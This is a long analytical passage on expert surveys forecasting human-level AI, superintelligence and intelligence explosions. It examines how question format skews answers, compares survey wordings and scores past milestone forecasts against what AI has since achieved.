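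| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

Respondents who named the year for a given probability of HLMI put a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20 years. Those who named the probability for a given year put a 10% chance at 10 years and a 50% chance at 40 years, twice as long in both cases.

The medians ought to agree. Let F*ᵢ*(*t*) be the probability that respondent *i* gives to HLMI within *t* years, and let T*ᵢ* be the number of years that the same person would give for a 50% chance. Since F*ᵢ* never falls,

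T*ᵢ* ≤ 20 exactly when F*ᵢ*(20) ≥ 50%.

A consistent respondent who puts the 50% point within 20 years would also give at least a 50% chance when asked about year 20. In the fixed-probabilities group, about half of the respondents put the 50% point at 20 years or less. About half of the other group should therefore have given 50% or more for year 20, and the median answer should have been close to 50%, but it was 30%.

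The combined forecasts differ by the same factor. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-probabilities answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years after 2023, while the fixed-years answers give a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years after. The published date of 2047 lies between them because the survey used both formats about equally. If AI Impacts had used only one format, the published date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later, even with the same opinions.

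For FAOL the medians look further apart, at 50% in 70 years and 10% in 50 years, but they are consistent if the probability rises steeply between those dates. The two groups can be compared directly only at 10%, which the fixed-years group reached at 50 years and the other group at 40. This gap is proportionally smaller than the one for HLMI. The gap at 50% is unknown because the fixed-years question didn't extend far enough for the median to reach 50%.

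The effect also appears for an ordinary job, so an unfamiliar definition can't be the cause. Adamczewski looked at forecasts of when machines will be able to replace retail salespeople. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier. In the fixed-years format, only about half gave a chance of 50% or more that it would happen by 2043. As with HLMI, the two shares should have been equal.

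### Why the format matters

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment in which the form of a question changed people's probability estimates. One group was asked about 24 quantities, such as the distance between two cities. For each, people gave either a low figure, which they thought had a 10% chance of being higher than the true value, or a high figure, which they thought had a 90% chance. A second group saw the first group's median figures and gave the odds that the true value was above the low figure or below the high one. Odds of 9 to 1 would have matched the first group's estimates, but the second group's median was 3 to 1.

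Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by anchoring, the habit of starting from an available number and adjusting too little. People who supply a value start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it, so their ranges are too narrow. People who supply a probability may start from even odds, or from the value in the question, and end up too close to 50%. When the researchers compared both groups' answers with the true values, the first group was overconfident and the second was too cautious.

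Their account fits only part of the HLMI result. A straight line through the fixed-probabilities medians gives about 77% at 40 years, while respondents who named a probability said 50%, which is closer to even odds. At 10 years, the line gives about 23%, but these respondents said 10%, which is further from even odds. Their answers were lower than the line at every date, which is consistent with a bias towards zero.

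Respondents may anchor on zero in both formats, since they know that HLMI doesn't exist today. Those who name a year could start from the present and count forward too few years, which gives an early date. Those who name a probability could start from 0% and move up too few points, which gives a late one. Anchoring would then push the two groups' forecasts apart. This is a guess, but a survey could test it by asking for the chance that HLMI will *not* have happened. Starting from 0% would then mean starting from certainty that HLMI will have happened, so forecasts should come out earlier.

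The format may also contain hints. Asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that the event will happen sooner or later, even though respondents can write "never". Offering 10, 20 and 40 years suggests that the organisers consider those the interesting dates, and some people may give a low, a middling and a higher number in that order. To test this, the organisers could offer a random half of respondents 25, 50 and 100 years instead. If the middle date still got about 30%, the position in the list would matter more than the date.

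In the fixed-years format, the survey's HLMI question uses 40 years where the other timing questions use 50. Grace and colleagues explain that an earlier round introduced this difference by mistake and that they kept it for consistency. Because every HLMI respondent in this format saw 40, the results can't show whether 50 would have changed their answers.

Research on elicitation gives a slight reason to prefer asking about fixed years. In 2008, Ali Abbas, David Budescu and colleagues compared the two approaches in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* and found that people were somewhat more accurate and consistent when they judged the probability of fixed values. That would favour the later HLMI date. But the advantage was small, and an experiment whose answers can be checked is a weak guide to forecasts several decades ahead, so the finding is not a good enough reason to discard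 the 2040 figure.

Question format affects the trend between survey rounds less than it affects the forecast dates themselves. Grace and colleagues note that even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022. They also find a move towards earlier dates when they compare only the fixed-probabilities answers. If a format adds roughly the same bias in each round, most of it cancels out when rounds are compared.

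### Examples of small probabilities

The most extreme effect comes from a question about existential risk rather than dates. Grace and colleagues report that Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates in two different ways how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the answers differed by a factor of almost a million.

The group with the lower answers first saw the odds of some unlikely events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They then answered in the form "1 in X" instead of as the usual percentage. The examples may have pulled people towards tiny numbers, or the new form may have let them express a tiny number that they already had in mind and couldn't easily write as a percentage. An experiment that varied the examples and the answer form separately would distinguish between these explanations.

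If the effect carried over to AI researchers, it would undermine one of the survey's best-known results, that the median respondent gives at least a 5% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that it's hard to see why they would write 5%. Anyone who reads 5% as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number would also have to explain why many respondents gave 10% or 50%.

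Her reply deals well with the idea that people round a tiny probability up, but less well with the possibility that they have no particular number in mind and take their cue from the scale. A box for a percentage suggests an answer between 1 and 99, much as the lightning example suggests odds of one in hundreds of thousands. In that case, people write 5% to express "unlikely, but worth worrying about" on that scale, not to round up a smaller number.

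Grace also argues that if seeing a few examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who have thought hard about AI risk should give lower numbers, because they will have come across such comparisons. But in the 2023 round, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that reflection lowers estimates, because people who are already worried are more likely to spend time thinking about the subject.

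She also points out that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be better. Both points are fair. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents' technical training may make them less easily swayed, which is plausible but untested. Testing it would take little extra work, because the survey already gives three wordings of the extinction question to random groups of more than 600 people each and could add a "1 in X" version as a fourth.

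Two of those three wordings produced inconsistent answers, as HLMI and FAOL had. One random group estimated the chance that "future AI advances" cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and another estimated the chance that "human inability to control" advanced AI does so. The first question includes everything in the second, so its answer should be at least as high. In the 2023 results that AI Impacts published, however, the median was 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one. Specifying how the disaster would happen probably made it easier to imagine.

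Not every change of wording affects the answers. In 2023, half of the respondents saw four examples of AI safety research before saying how much priority it deserves, and the other half also saw a fifth, about bias. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in their answers. The short answer scale, from "much less" to "much more", may be part of the reason. People can choose between "more" and "much more" without a precise figure in mind, but they have to produce one when asked for a probability.

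### Whether researchers hold stable beliefs

Most respondents probably work out a forecast when they see the question. If they all had one in mind already, asking for a year and asking for a probability would give consistent answers, but the two formats give different ones. This is hardly surprising, since only 7.6% told Grace and colleagues that they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive.

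However, different groups of researchers give similar answers when the wording stays the same. In 2023, authors from the two original venues and authors from the four new ones answered the same questions, and their 50% dates differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for FAOL. Researchers seem to share a rough view of how AI will develop, and the form of the question determines how they turn that view into a number.

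Nobody answered in both formats, so the experiments also reveal little about how the format affects any single person. The 17-year difference could come from nearly everyone shifting somewhat or from a minority shifting a lot. Some of the 7.6% may have firm forecasts that would not change with the format. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same people the HLMI question in both formats, showing them where their answers conflict and letting them choose which to change. If most people settled on similar curves whichever format came first, they would have a stable view that a quick survey fails to capture. If the final curves still depended on the starting format, there would be little reason to think that people had a precise belief.

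Averaging the answers to several wordings gives the experts' true opinion only if the wordings cause errors in opposite directions and of similar size. Anchoring on zero would cause such errors in the two formats, but nobody has shown that it explains the difference between them, and no comparable argument exists for averaging HLMI with FAOL.

It is safer to rely on statements that hold under every wording. "Researchers expect HLMI to be more likely than not by 2060" holds for both question formats in the 2023 round, which gave 2040 and 2057. "Researchers expect machines to be able to do all human work this century" holds for HLMI, but it failed for FAOL in 2023, when the date was 2116. In 2024 the FAOL date also fell within this century, by two years.

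## What surveys ask about AI beyond human level

Researchers who agree on a date for HLMI could still disagree about what happens afterward, such as whether machines will stay close to human level for decades or far surpass it within months. In an early survey in 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues. According to Müller and Bostrom, he asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

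Later surveys ask about both superintelligence, which is a level of ability, and an intelligence explosion, which is an acceleration in progress. In an intelligence explosion, AI does the research that improves AI, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. Suppose each generation of AI designs a successor twice as capable. If the first design takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is less than 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 and so on), however many generations there are. If every design takes 12 months, ability still doubles each year, but the doublings come no faster. If improvements become harder to find, so that each design takes longer than the last, progress slows. Much of the debate about an intelligence explosion is about which of these patterns is realistic.

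### What counts as superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI, which they defined as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human, would exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years. Respondents picked each probability from a menu in steps of 1%. The medians were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

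People from the artificial general intelligence conferences gave a median probability of 90% for superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, while the most-cited AI authors gave 50%. The conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which pulled the overall figure up to 75%. Müller and Bostrom's summary, that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, describes the conference-goers well but not the most-cited authors.

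ESPAI asks about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", explained in brackets as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A more recent poll, by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026, questioned 103 authors of AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report of the results, the poll described superintelligence as a system well beyond the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields, and 5.9% of respondents thought it already existed.

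| Wording | Whom the machine must beat | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's own definition, which Müller and Bostrom quote | Humans | Virtually all domains, in cognitive performance | "Greatly" |
| Müller and Bostrom's question | Every human | Most professions | "Greatly" |
| ESPAI | Humans, level not stated | All professions | "Vastly", in ability or in cost |
| Cybernews poll | The best human experts | A wide range of intellectual fields | Considerably |

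A system that far outperformed every mathematician, lawyer and programmer but couldn't nurse a patient would count as superintelligent in the Cybernews poll. It would not meet ESPAI's criterion, and whether it met Müller and Bostrom's would depend on how many professions require physical work.

### ESPAI's three questions

AI Impacts divides its questions on this subject among random groups, so that each person answers only one of them.

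The *argument question* gives respondents a short argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in those systems will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. In less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times as fast). Respondents choose one of five ranges for the probability that the argument is "broadly correct".

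For the *speed-up question*, respondents assume that HLMI will exist and estimate the chance that machine intelligence will dramatically speed up global technological progress, for example by a factor of ten, within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI's arrival. The *superintelligence question* has the same assumption and periods, but is about the chance that there will be machines vastly better than humans at all professions.

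Grace and colleagues report these medians:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument broadly correct | About even chance | About even chance | About even chance |
| Speed-up within 2 years / 30 years of HLMI | 20% / 80% | 20% / 80% | 20% / 80% |
| Superintelligence within 2 years / 30 years of HLMI | 10% / 50% | 10% / 60% | 10% / 60% |

The median answer falls just inside the "about even chance" range, which covers 41% to 60%. Of the 299 people who answered the argument question in 2023, 47% thought the argument more likely wrong than right, with 23% choosing the lowest range (0–20%) and 24% the next (21–40%). Only 29% chose one of the two ranges above 60%. If answers within the middle range are spread evenly, the median is about 43%. Describing researchers as "evenly divided" therefore slightly overstates their support for the argument.

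Oddly, these medians barely moved between 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast date for HLMI came forward by 13 years. Researchers may have changed their minds about when HLMI will arrive but not about what it will lead to. But people also tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 20% while many individual answers shift, then jump all at once.

The 2024 answers on whether AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power are a likely example of such a jump. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general version rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

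ESPAI and the Müller and Bostrom survey also asked respondents to spread probabilities over five outcomes for how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run. The average chance of an "extremely good" outcome was almost the same, at 24% in the Müller and Bostrom survey (2012–13) and 23% in ESPAI (2023). The average chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 18% in the older survey and 9% in ESPAI. But the two groups in the older survey made up mostly of technical AI researchers gave 6% and 8%, so the higher figure came from the conference audiences.

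### Do the answers fit together?

The three groups were random, so if one event logically includes another, the group with the wider event should give the higher probability.

The speed-up and superintelligence answers pass this test. Machines vastly better than people at all professions would be vastly better at research, and it's hard to see how they could exist for long without speeding up technology. So the chance of the speed-up within a given time after HLMI should be at least as large as the chance of vastly better machines within the same time. It is, at 20% against 10% for two years and 80% against 60% for thirty. The speed-up doesn't require vastly better machines, because millions of machine researchers of roughly human ability might also cause it.

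Someone who held both 30-year medians would still have to believe something rather specific. The chance of a speed-up without vastly better machines would be at least

S(30) − V(30) = 80% − 60% = 20%.

That means there is at least a one in five chance both that technology at some point advances ten times as fast as before and that, 30 years after HLMI, no machine is vastly better than people at every profession. This could happen if the speed-up came very late or soon ended, or if a few professions, such as nursing, left little room for improvement.

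The words "or vastly cheaper" make that position harder to defend. By definition, an HLMI machine already does the work better than a person and at a lower cost. Suppose it costs just under a human wage at first, and the cost then halves every three years, a rate invented for illustration. After 30 years the cost has halved ten times, and the machine costs about a thousandth of what a person does. Ordinary progress would be enough to satisfy the question, without any explosion. Someone reading the question literally might give a lower probability because of physical work, since motors and metal don't get cheaper as fast as computing, but 60% still looks low. Many respondents probably thought about ability and overlooked the words in brackets. The conflict here is between the answers and the question's wording, not between groups of respondents.

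The answers to the argument question and the speed-up question can be reconciled, although they seem to conflict. The first got "about even" for something that happens in under five years, while the second got only 20% for two years. If AI takes over research as soon as HLMI arrives, and we read the argument as a firm prediction, then S(5) should be at least as high as the chance that the argument is right, about 43%. That is possible because S(5) can lie anywhere between S(2), which is 20%, and S(30), which is 80%. But the curve would have to be uneven. A straight line from 20% to 80% gives only 26% at year five, whereas reaching 43% requires a rise of 23 points in three years, followed by 37 points over the next twenty-five.

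The wording makes even that unnecessary. The argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect, which is easier to accept than a claim that it will. It also starts from AI systems already doing nearly all research, while HLMI means only that they are able to. If laboratories took five years to hand the work over, the answer to the two-year question could be close to zero even if the argument were correct.

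These forecasts are harder to reconcile with those for FAOL, the automation of all occupations. Machines vastly better than people at all professions can surely do every occupation, however a respondent distinguishes tasks from occupations. Yet adding 30 years to the 2023 survey's date for HLMI makes such machines more likely than not by 2077, while FAOL doesn't reach an even chance until 2116.

Adding the dates exaggerates the conflict, because HLMI has only a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 in the first place. The probabilities have to be multiplied:

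P(vastly better by 2077) ≥ P(HLMI by 2047) × P(vastly better within 30 years of HLMI) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

This calculation treats the 60% median as the group's view and assumes that it applies equally to an early or late HLMI. The published FAOL forecast reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, and a straight line between those points also gives 30% by 2077. The forecasts therefore agree only if HLMI has no chance of arriving after 2047 with superintelligence following soon after, and if machines have no chance of being able to do every job by 2077 without being *vastly* better at all of them. Since both are quite possible, the FAOL forecast is too low to agree with the superintelligence answers. The gap between HLMI and FAOL thus remains in a comparison that doesn't depend on how people understand "task".

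Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but thought there was a substantial chance of one. The two-year answers support this, as does participants' tendency to doubt the argument for an explosion. The 30-year answers add little either way, because an 80% chance of tenfold faster progress within three decades is consistent with both a sudden explosion in year three and a gradual build-up to year thirty.

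### The trouble with "after HLMI"

HLMI arrives only when machines master the last task, and by then they may have been far ahead of people at most others for a long time. A respondent might expect AI to outdo human scientists in 2035, technological progress to increase dramatically right away, and a robot to match a good plumber only in 2050. HLMI would then come 15 years after the increase began. Asked whether progress will dramatically increase within two years of HLMI, this respondent could reasonably give a low number, because the increase would be long past. So a low answer can come from someone who expects no dramatic increase or from someone who expects it well before HLMI.

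The question also doesn't specify the starting rate of progress. If technology already advances five times as fast as today when HLMI arrives, doubling that speed would bring it to ten times today's rate. One respondent might count that as the factor of ten, while another would measure from HLMI's arrival and require fifty times today's rate.

People who picture HLMI in the same way may still imagine it arriving in different decades, and a single conditional probability averages over all of them. Suppose a respondent gives a 30% chance that automated research produces HLMI quickly and a 70% chance that HLMI arrives slowly. They put the chance of superintelligence two years after HLMI at 50% in the fast scenario and 5% in the slow one. Their answer to the two-year question should then be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 18.5%, which describes neither scenario. AI Impacts publishes the anonymised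 answers, so an analyst could check whether people who expect HLMI soon also expect more to follow from it quickly.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and, if HLMI arrives, a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it. Multiplying these gives a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070, plus the chance that HLMI arrives after 2040 and superintelligence follows before 2070. Readers often drop the condition that HLMI must come first, which makes it easy to misread these answers as a forecast that superintelligence will probably arrive by 2070.

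### No unit for "vastly better"

There is no standard measure of the rate of technological progress. Economists might use growth in output per worker. At 1.5% a year, it doubles in about 47 years, and at ten times that rate it doubles in about five. An engineer might prefer the price of computing, and a doctor the number of new medicines approved. AI could find promising drugs ten times as fast while approvals hardly changed, because patients in a trial still have to take the drug and wait. Two respondents with identical expectations about AI could then give 10% and 90%, depending on which measure they had in mind. "Global" could also refer to either the frontier of knowledge or the technology that most of the world uses.

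Ability is no easier to measure. Chess has a rating scale that turns a difference in strength into a chance of winning, but nothing similar exists for teaching or social work. Some jobs also leave little room for noticeable improvement. If a good translator makes one mistake in a thousand sentences and a machine makes one in a million, the machine is a thousand times more accurate, but most readers would never notice the difference. In such work, being "vastly cheaper" may be the only way for a machine to be vastly better, so ESPAI has good reason to include the phrase, and it matters that respondents notice it.

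The same vagueness makes it risky to compare surveys. Müller and Bostrom's respondents and ESPAI's both gave a median probability of 10% for superintelligence within two years. Müller and Bostrom counted the two years from a lower level of ability, which leaves more progress to make, and required the machine to surpass "every human". ESPAI required all professions instead of most, and accepted low cost in place of high ability. These differences would shift the estimates in opposite directions, so the matching medians may be a coincidence.

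### Asking when AI will do AI research

Surveys can ask directly about AI doing AI research, which the feedback loop depends on. Respondents don't need to assume anything about HLMI to answer, because they are forecasting only one kind of work. The question also comes closer to what could cause an intelligence explosion, since AI can lag at work such as plumbing without slowing the feedback loop.

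ESPAI asks when the work of AI researchers will become automatable, which respondents expect to happen after HLMI. Of the survey's four named occupations, this is the only one that respondents in 2023 expected to become automatable earlier than respondents in 2016 had. Its expected date also moved the most between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues estimate that it came forward by about 22 years (95% interval 9 to 35) among respondents who were asked to name a year. Although respondents know this job better than any other on the list, 90.3% of those who saw the version that asks for a year answered it, the lowest share for any question in the survey.

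The occupation question has a weakness of its own, because it asks only about the end of the process. A laboratory in which AI did 95% of the work and people did the rest would not have automated the job, though its research might look nothing like it does now. How much faster it would go depends on the part that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

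1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes five times as fast, the researcher's work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.7. To reach a factor of ten, the "order of magnitude" in ESPAI's argument, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly, or more than 90% at a finite speed. The formula assumes the mix of work stays the same, so it underestimates the speedup if researchers find ways to do less of the slow part.

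Another ESPAI question bears on what the slow part might be. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that various inputs to AI progress had been half as large over the past decade. For computing, this meant that costs had fallen only about half as far on a logarithmic scale. Respondents thought the change in computing would have held AI back more than halving researchers' effort, funding, work on training data or progress in algorithms. If they are right, many machine researchers sharing the same computers would help less than one might expect from their number. The evidence is weak, because a suspicious number of respondents answered 0% or 100%, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that some misunderstood the question.

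LEAP, the standing panel of experts and superforecasters, took up the subject in November and December 2025. The organisers designed that wave to get forecasts of how AI might improve AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The published highlights cover quantities that people outside AI laboratories can measure, such as scores on hard programming problems. The median expert expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. Experts also expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies until 2040, roughly half the 2019 share.

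These questions have measurable answers, but the answers don't show how much of AI research the panel expects AI to be doing. Value per employee rises if AI takes over research, but it also rises in a stock-market bubble, which some panellists gave as their reason. Junior hiring can fall because of AI or because of the wider economy. The forecast for the largest data centres may be the most relevant, because the supply of computing limits how many experiments automated researchers could run. Experts expected the total capacity of these centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030.

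### What 25 researchers said in interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the reasons behind people's views, which survey answers leave out. It is based on interviews with 25 people, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The usual reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk arrive faster. In 17 interviews, people worried that institutions and human understanding wouldn't keep up.

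The 20 out of 25 figure is not an estimate for the whole field, because the team found some of the 182 people it invited by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, and others through colleagues' recommendations. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and the AI model Claude sorted participants into the positions shown in the charts. The team also defined the systems in question broadly for participants, as ones that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. A good coding assistant might already have met that definition in 2025, so participants who agreed about the risk may have had very different systems in mind.

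In the interviews, most participants expected AI to progress from helping with code to handling parts of a project and then to running whole research cycles, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out an experiment from knowing which one is worth running, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise an important idea in advance, and that a model trained on ordinary papers will learn to produce ordinary ideas.

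Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Participants offered both social and technical explanations for this difference. One said that an academic who raises the subject risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen AI improve fast and earlier arguments turn out to be false. Participants at the companies also said that believers tend to leave academia to join them, while more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. These pressures work in opposite directions and don't show who is right. The disagreement about choosing experiments is better to pursue because someone could test it.

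Some participants named evidence that would change their minds. One company researcher relied on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured in the time a person would need, as tracked by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The researcher assumed that this length doubled every four months and thought it would reach 40 hours, a working week, after about five more doublings. Five doublings would take 20 months, until roughly spring 2027. Another participant, a forecaster, warned about using such thresholds as regulatory "red lines", because the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the danger people care about. Survey writers face the same trade-off when they ask about a test score instead of an "intelligence explosion".

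### What laboratories reported in 2026

One interviewee said it would be most useful to measure directly how much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies. A year later, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to do this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the report they published on 5 November. They concluded that AI development at the company was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

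A doubling is far short of a tenfold speed-up, and METR measured AI progress at one company by scores on well-specified tests, not the global rate of technological improvement. The result neither confirms nor refutes ESPAI's argument about an intelligence explosion. It does show that AI can begin to speed up AI progress well before machines do every task better than people, whereas ESPAI's speed-up question covers only the period after HLMI. It also fits the early stages that the interviewees described. By the formula above, AI could double the speed of research by making five-eighths of the work five times as fast, with people still doing the rest. The doubling therefore doesn't settle whether AI will learn to choose good experiments, which the academics doubt.

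Some researchers think that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already exists. In the Cybernews poll a month earlier, 26.2% of respondents said so, and another 21.4% expected it within two years, according to Playtech. Slightly fewer, 22.3%, said that artificial general intelligence existed. With 103 respondents, the difference is about four people, but it suggests that some of them don't think AI must reach human level before it can improve AI. The definition made it easy to say yes, since it required only that a system *contribute* to building a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human involvement. According to METR, AI models were already contributing at Anthropic, but nothing in its account suggests that they could continue with little human help.

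Outsiders can't check how far along the process is. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's report, saying it could help competitors speed up their research. Of the 20 interviewees who took a clear position, half had expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only four had expected a public release. If companies do keep these models to themselves, most people who answer a survey about AI's share of AI research will have to guess the current share before they can forecast a future one.

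## Narrow milestones and how the forecasts have fared

Researchers' forecasts of smaller achievements can be checked much sooner than their forecasts of HLMI, which may take decades to check. Since 2016, ESPAI has included a list of narrow tasks alongside its questions about all human work, and enough time has passed to compare some of the forecasts for those tasks with what happened.

### ESPAI's list of tasks

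The 2023 round covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry as fast as the median clothing-store employee to writing a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. Thirty-two date from 2016. Grace and colleagues added the other seven in 2023, most of them closer to paid work in technology, such as building a website that takes payments or patching a security flaw in widely used software. All seven require the machine to finish without further human input, which most of the older tasks do not.

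Respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. This definition works even for tasks that nobody has a good reason to automate. It also means that a task becomes feasible before it is first demonstrated. If a lab starts work on a laundry robot in January 2030 and shows it folding shirts that October, the task was feasible by January.

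Each task received around 250 estimates. In the combined forecasts, all but six of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The six were wiring a house, working out the equations that govern a virtual world, replicating a machine-learning paper, producing a new one, proving publishable theorems and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% dates for the 32 older tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the HLMI date moved earlier by 13 years. The difference is partly arithmetic, because a date five years away can't move 13 years earlier.

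### Tasks that AI may already have done

Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already done it. The combined 2023 forecasts necessarily put all of these tasks in the future, because AI Impacts fits each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a curve that begins on the day of the survey. Even a task that every respondent considered done would get a date shortly after the survey.

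This also affects comparisons between rounds. Grace and colleagues report that forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later. The 18 appear to be the tasks on the 2016 round's chart. For four of those (StarCraft, poker, laundry and the video game Angry Birds), the dates forecast in 2016 had already passed by October 2023, so the forecasts could only move later, whether or not researchers had become more pessimistic.

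If AI has arguably already done a task, a forecast date several years ahead would mostly reflect how people read the question. One of the tasks is to write simple Python code, such as the sorting algorithm quicksort. By 2023 any good chatbot could do this on request. But the full wording gives the system only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, and chatbots had been trained on many quicksort programs. A literal reader could conclude that no system had come close, while most people would say that AI had done it long ago.

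Respondents may also take the question as a hint that the milestone hasn't been reached, because people don't usually ask how long something will take if it has already happened. And a specialist in computer vision may not know how well machines play poker. AI Impacts could separate these cases by adding an "already feasible" box and asking those who tick it to name the system.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

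Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts for all 32 tasks. Nobody can observe feasibility directly, so Levermore counted a task as feasible by February 2022, five and a half years after the survey, if an AI had publicly done it by February 2023. Ten tasks met this criterion, though Levermore thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. The median forecasts implied about 9.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

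B = (1/N) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the probability given to task *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the task was done and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. If they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, the score would have worsened to about 0.27, and if they had expected it all one and a half times sooner, to 0.29. On this evidence they judged the overall pace well.

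They were less good at judging which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, roughly the researchers' own average, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as their score. Levermore's method slightly handicaps the researchers by rounding each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, but drawing straight lines between those points also gives them 0.22. Their order was still better than a random one. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks once, the score worsened to 0.31, though the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

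AI had achieved four of the eight tasks they had considered at least as likely as not by then. The other four were three video-game tasks and folding laundry. AI had also achieved six of the 24 tasks they had considered less likely, mostly ones involving language or code, such as transcribing noisy speech and answering open-ended questions. The forecasts for games may have been less wrong than they look, because few labs have any reason to build an Angry Birds champion, and the task may have been feasible for years without anyone doing it. Levermore points out that the total of ten is therefore a conservative count.

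The table compares eight forecasts with what happened. The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which combined both question formats. The verdicts for February 2023 are Levermore's.

| Task | Survey | 50% date | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2016 | 2019 | Not by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | Yes. The program Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 |
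| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | 2024 | Yes, by February 2023 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Not by February 2023, but very likely with GPT-4 a month later |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Yes, by November 2025 |
| Find and patch a flaw in widely used software | 2023 | 2033 or earlier | Yes, by August 2025, in a contest run by the US research agency DARPA |
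| Wire a new house | 2023 | 2040 | No known demonstration |

The Putnam forecast was much further off than the others. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. In 2016, the median respondent gave AI only a 10% chance of matching the best entrants by 2031. Levermore scored the forecasts too early to catch this error, because in February 2023 the forecast of 2050 still looked safe.

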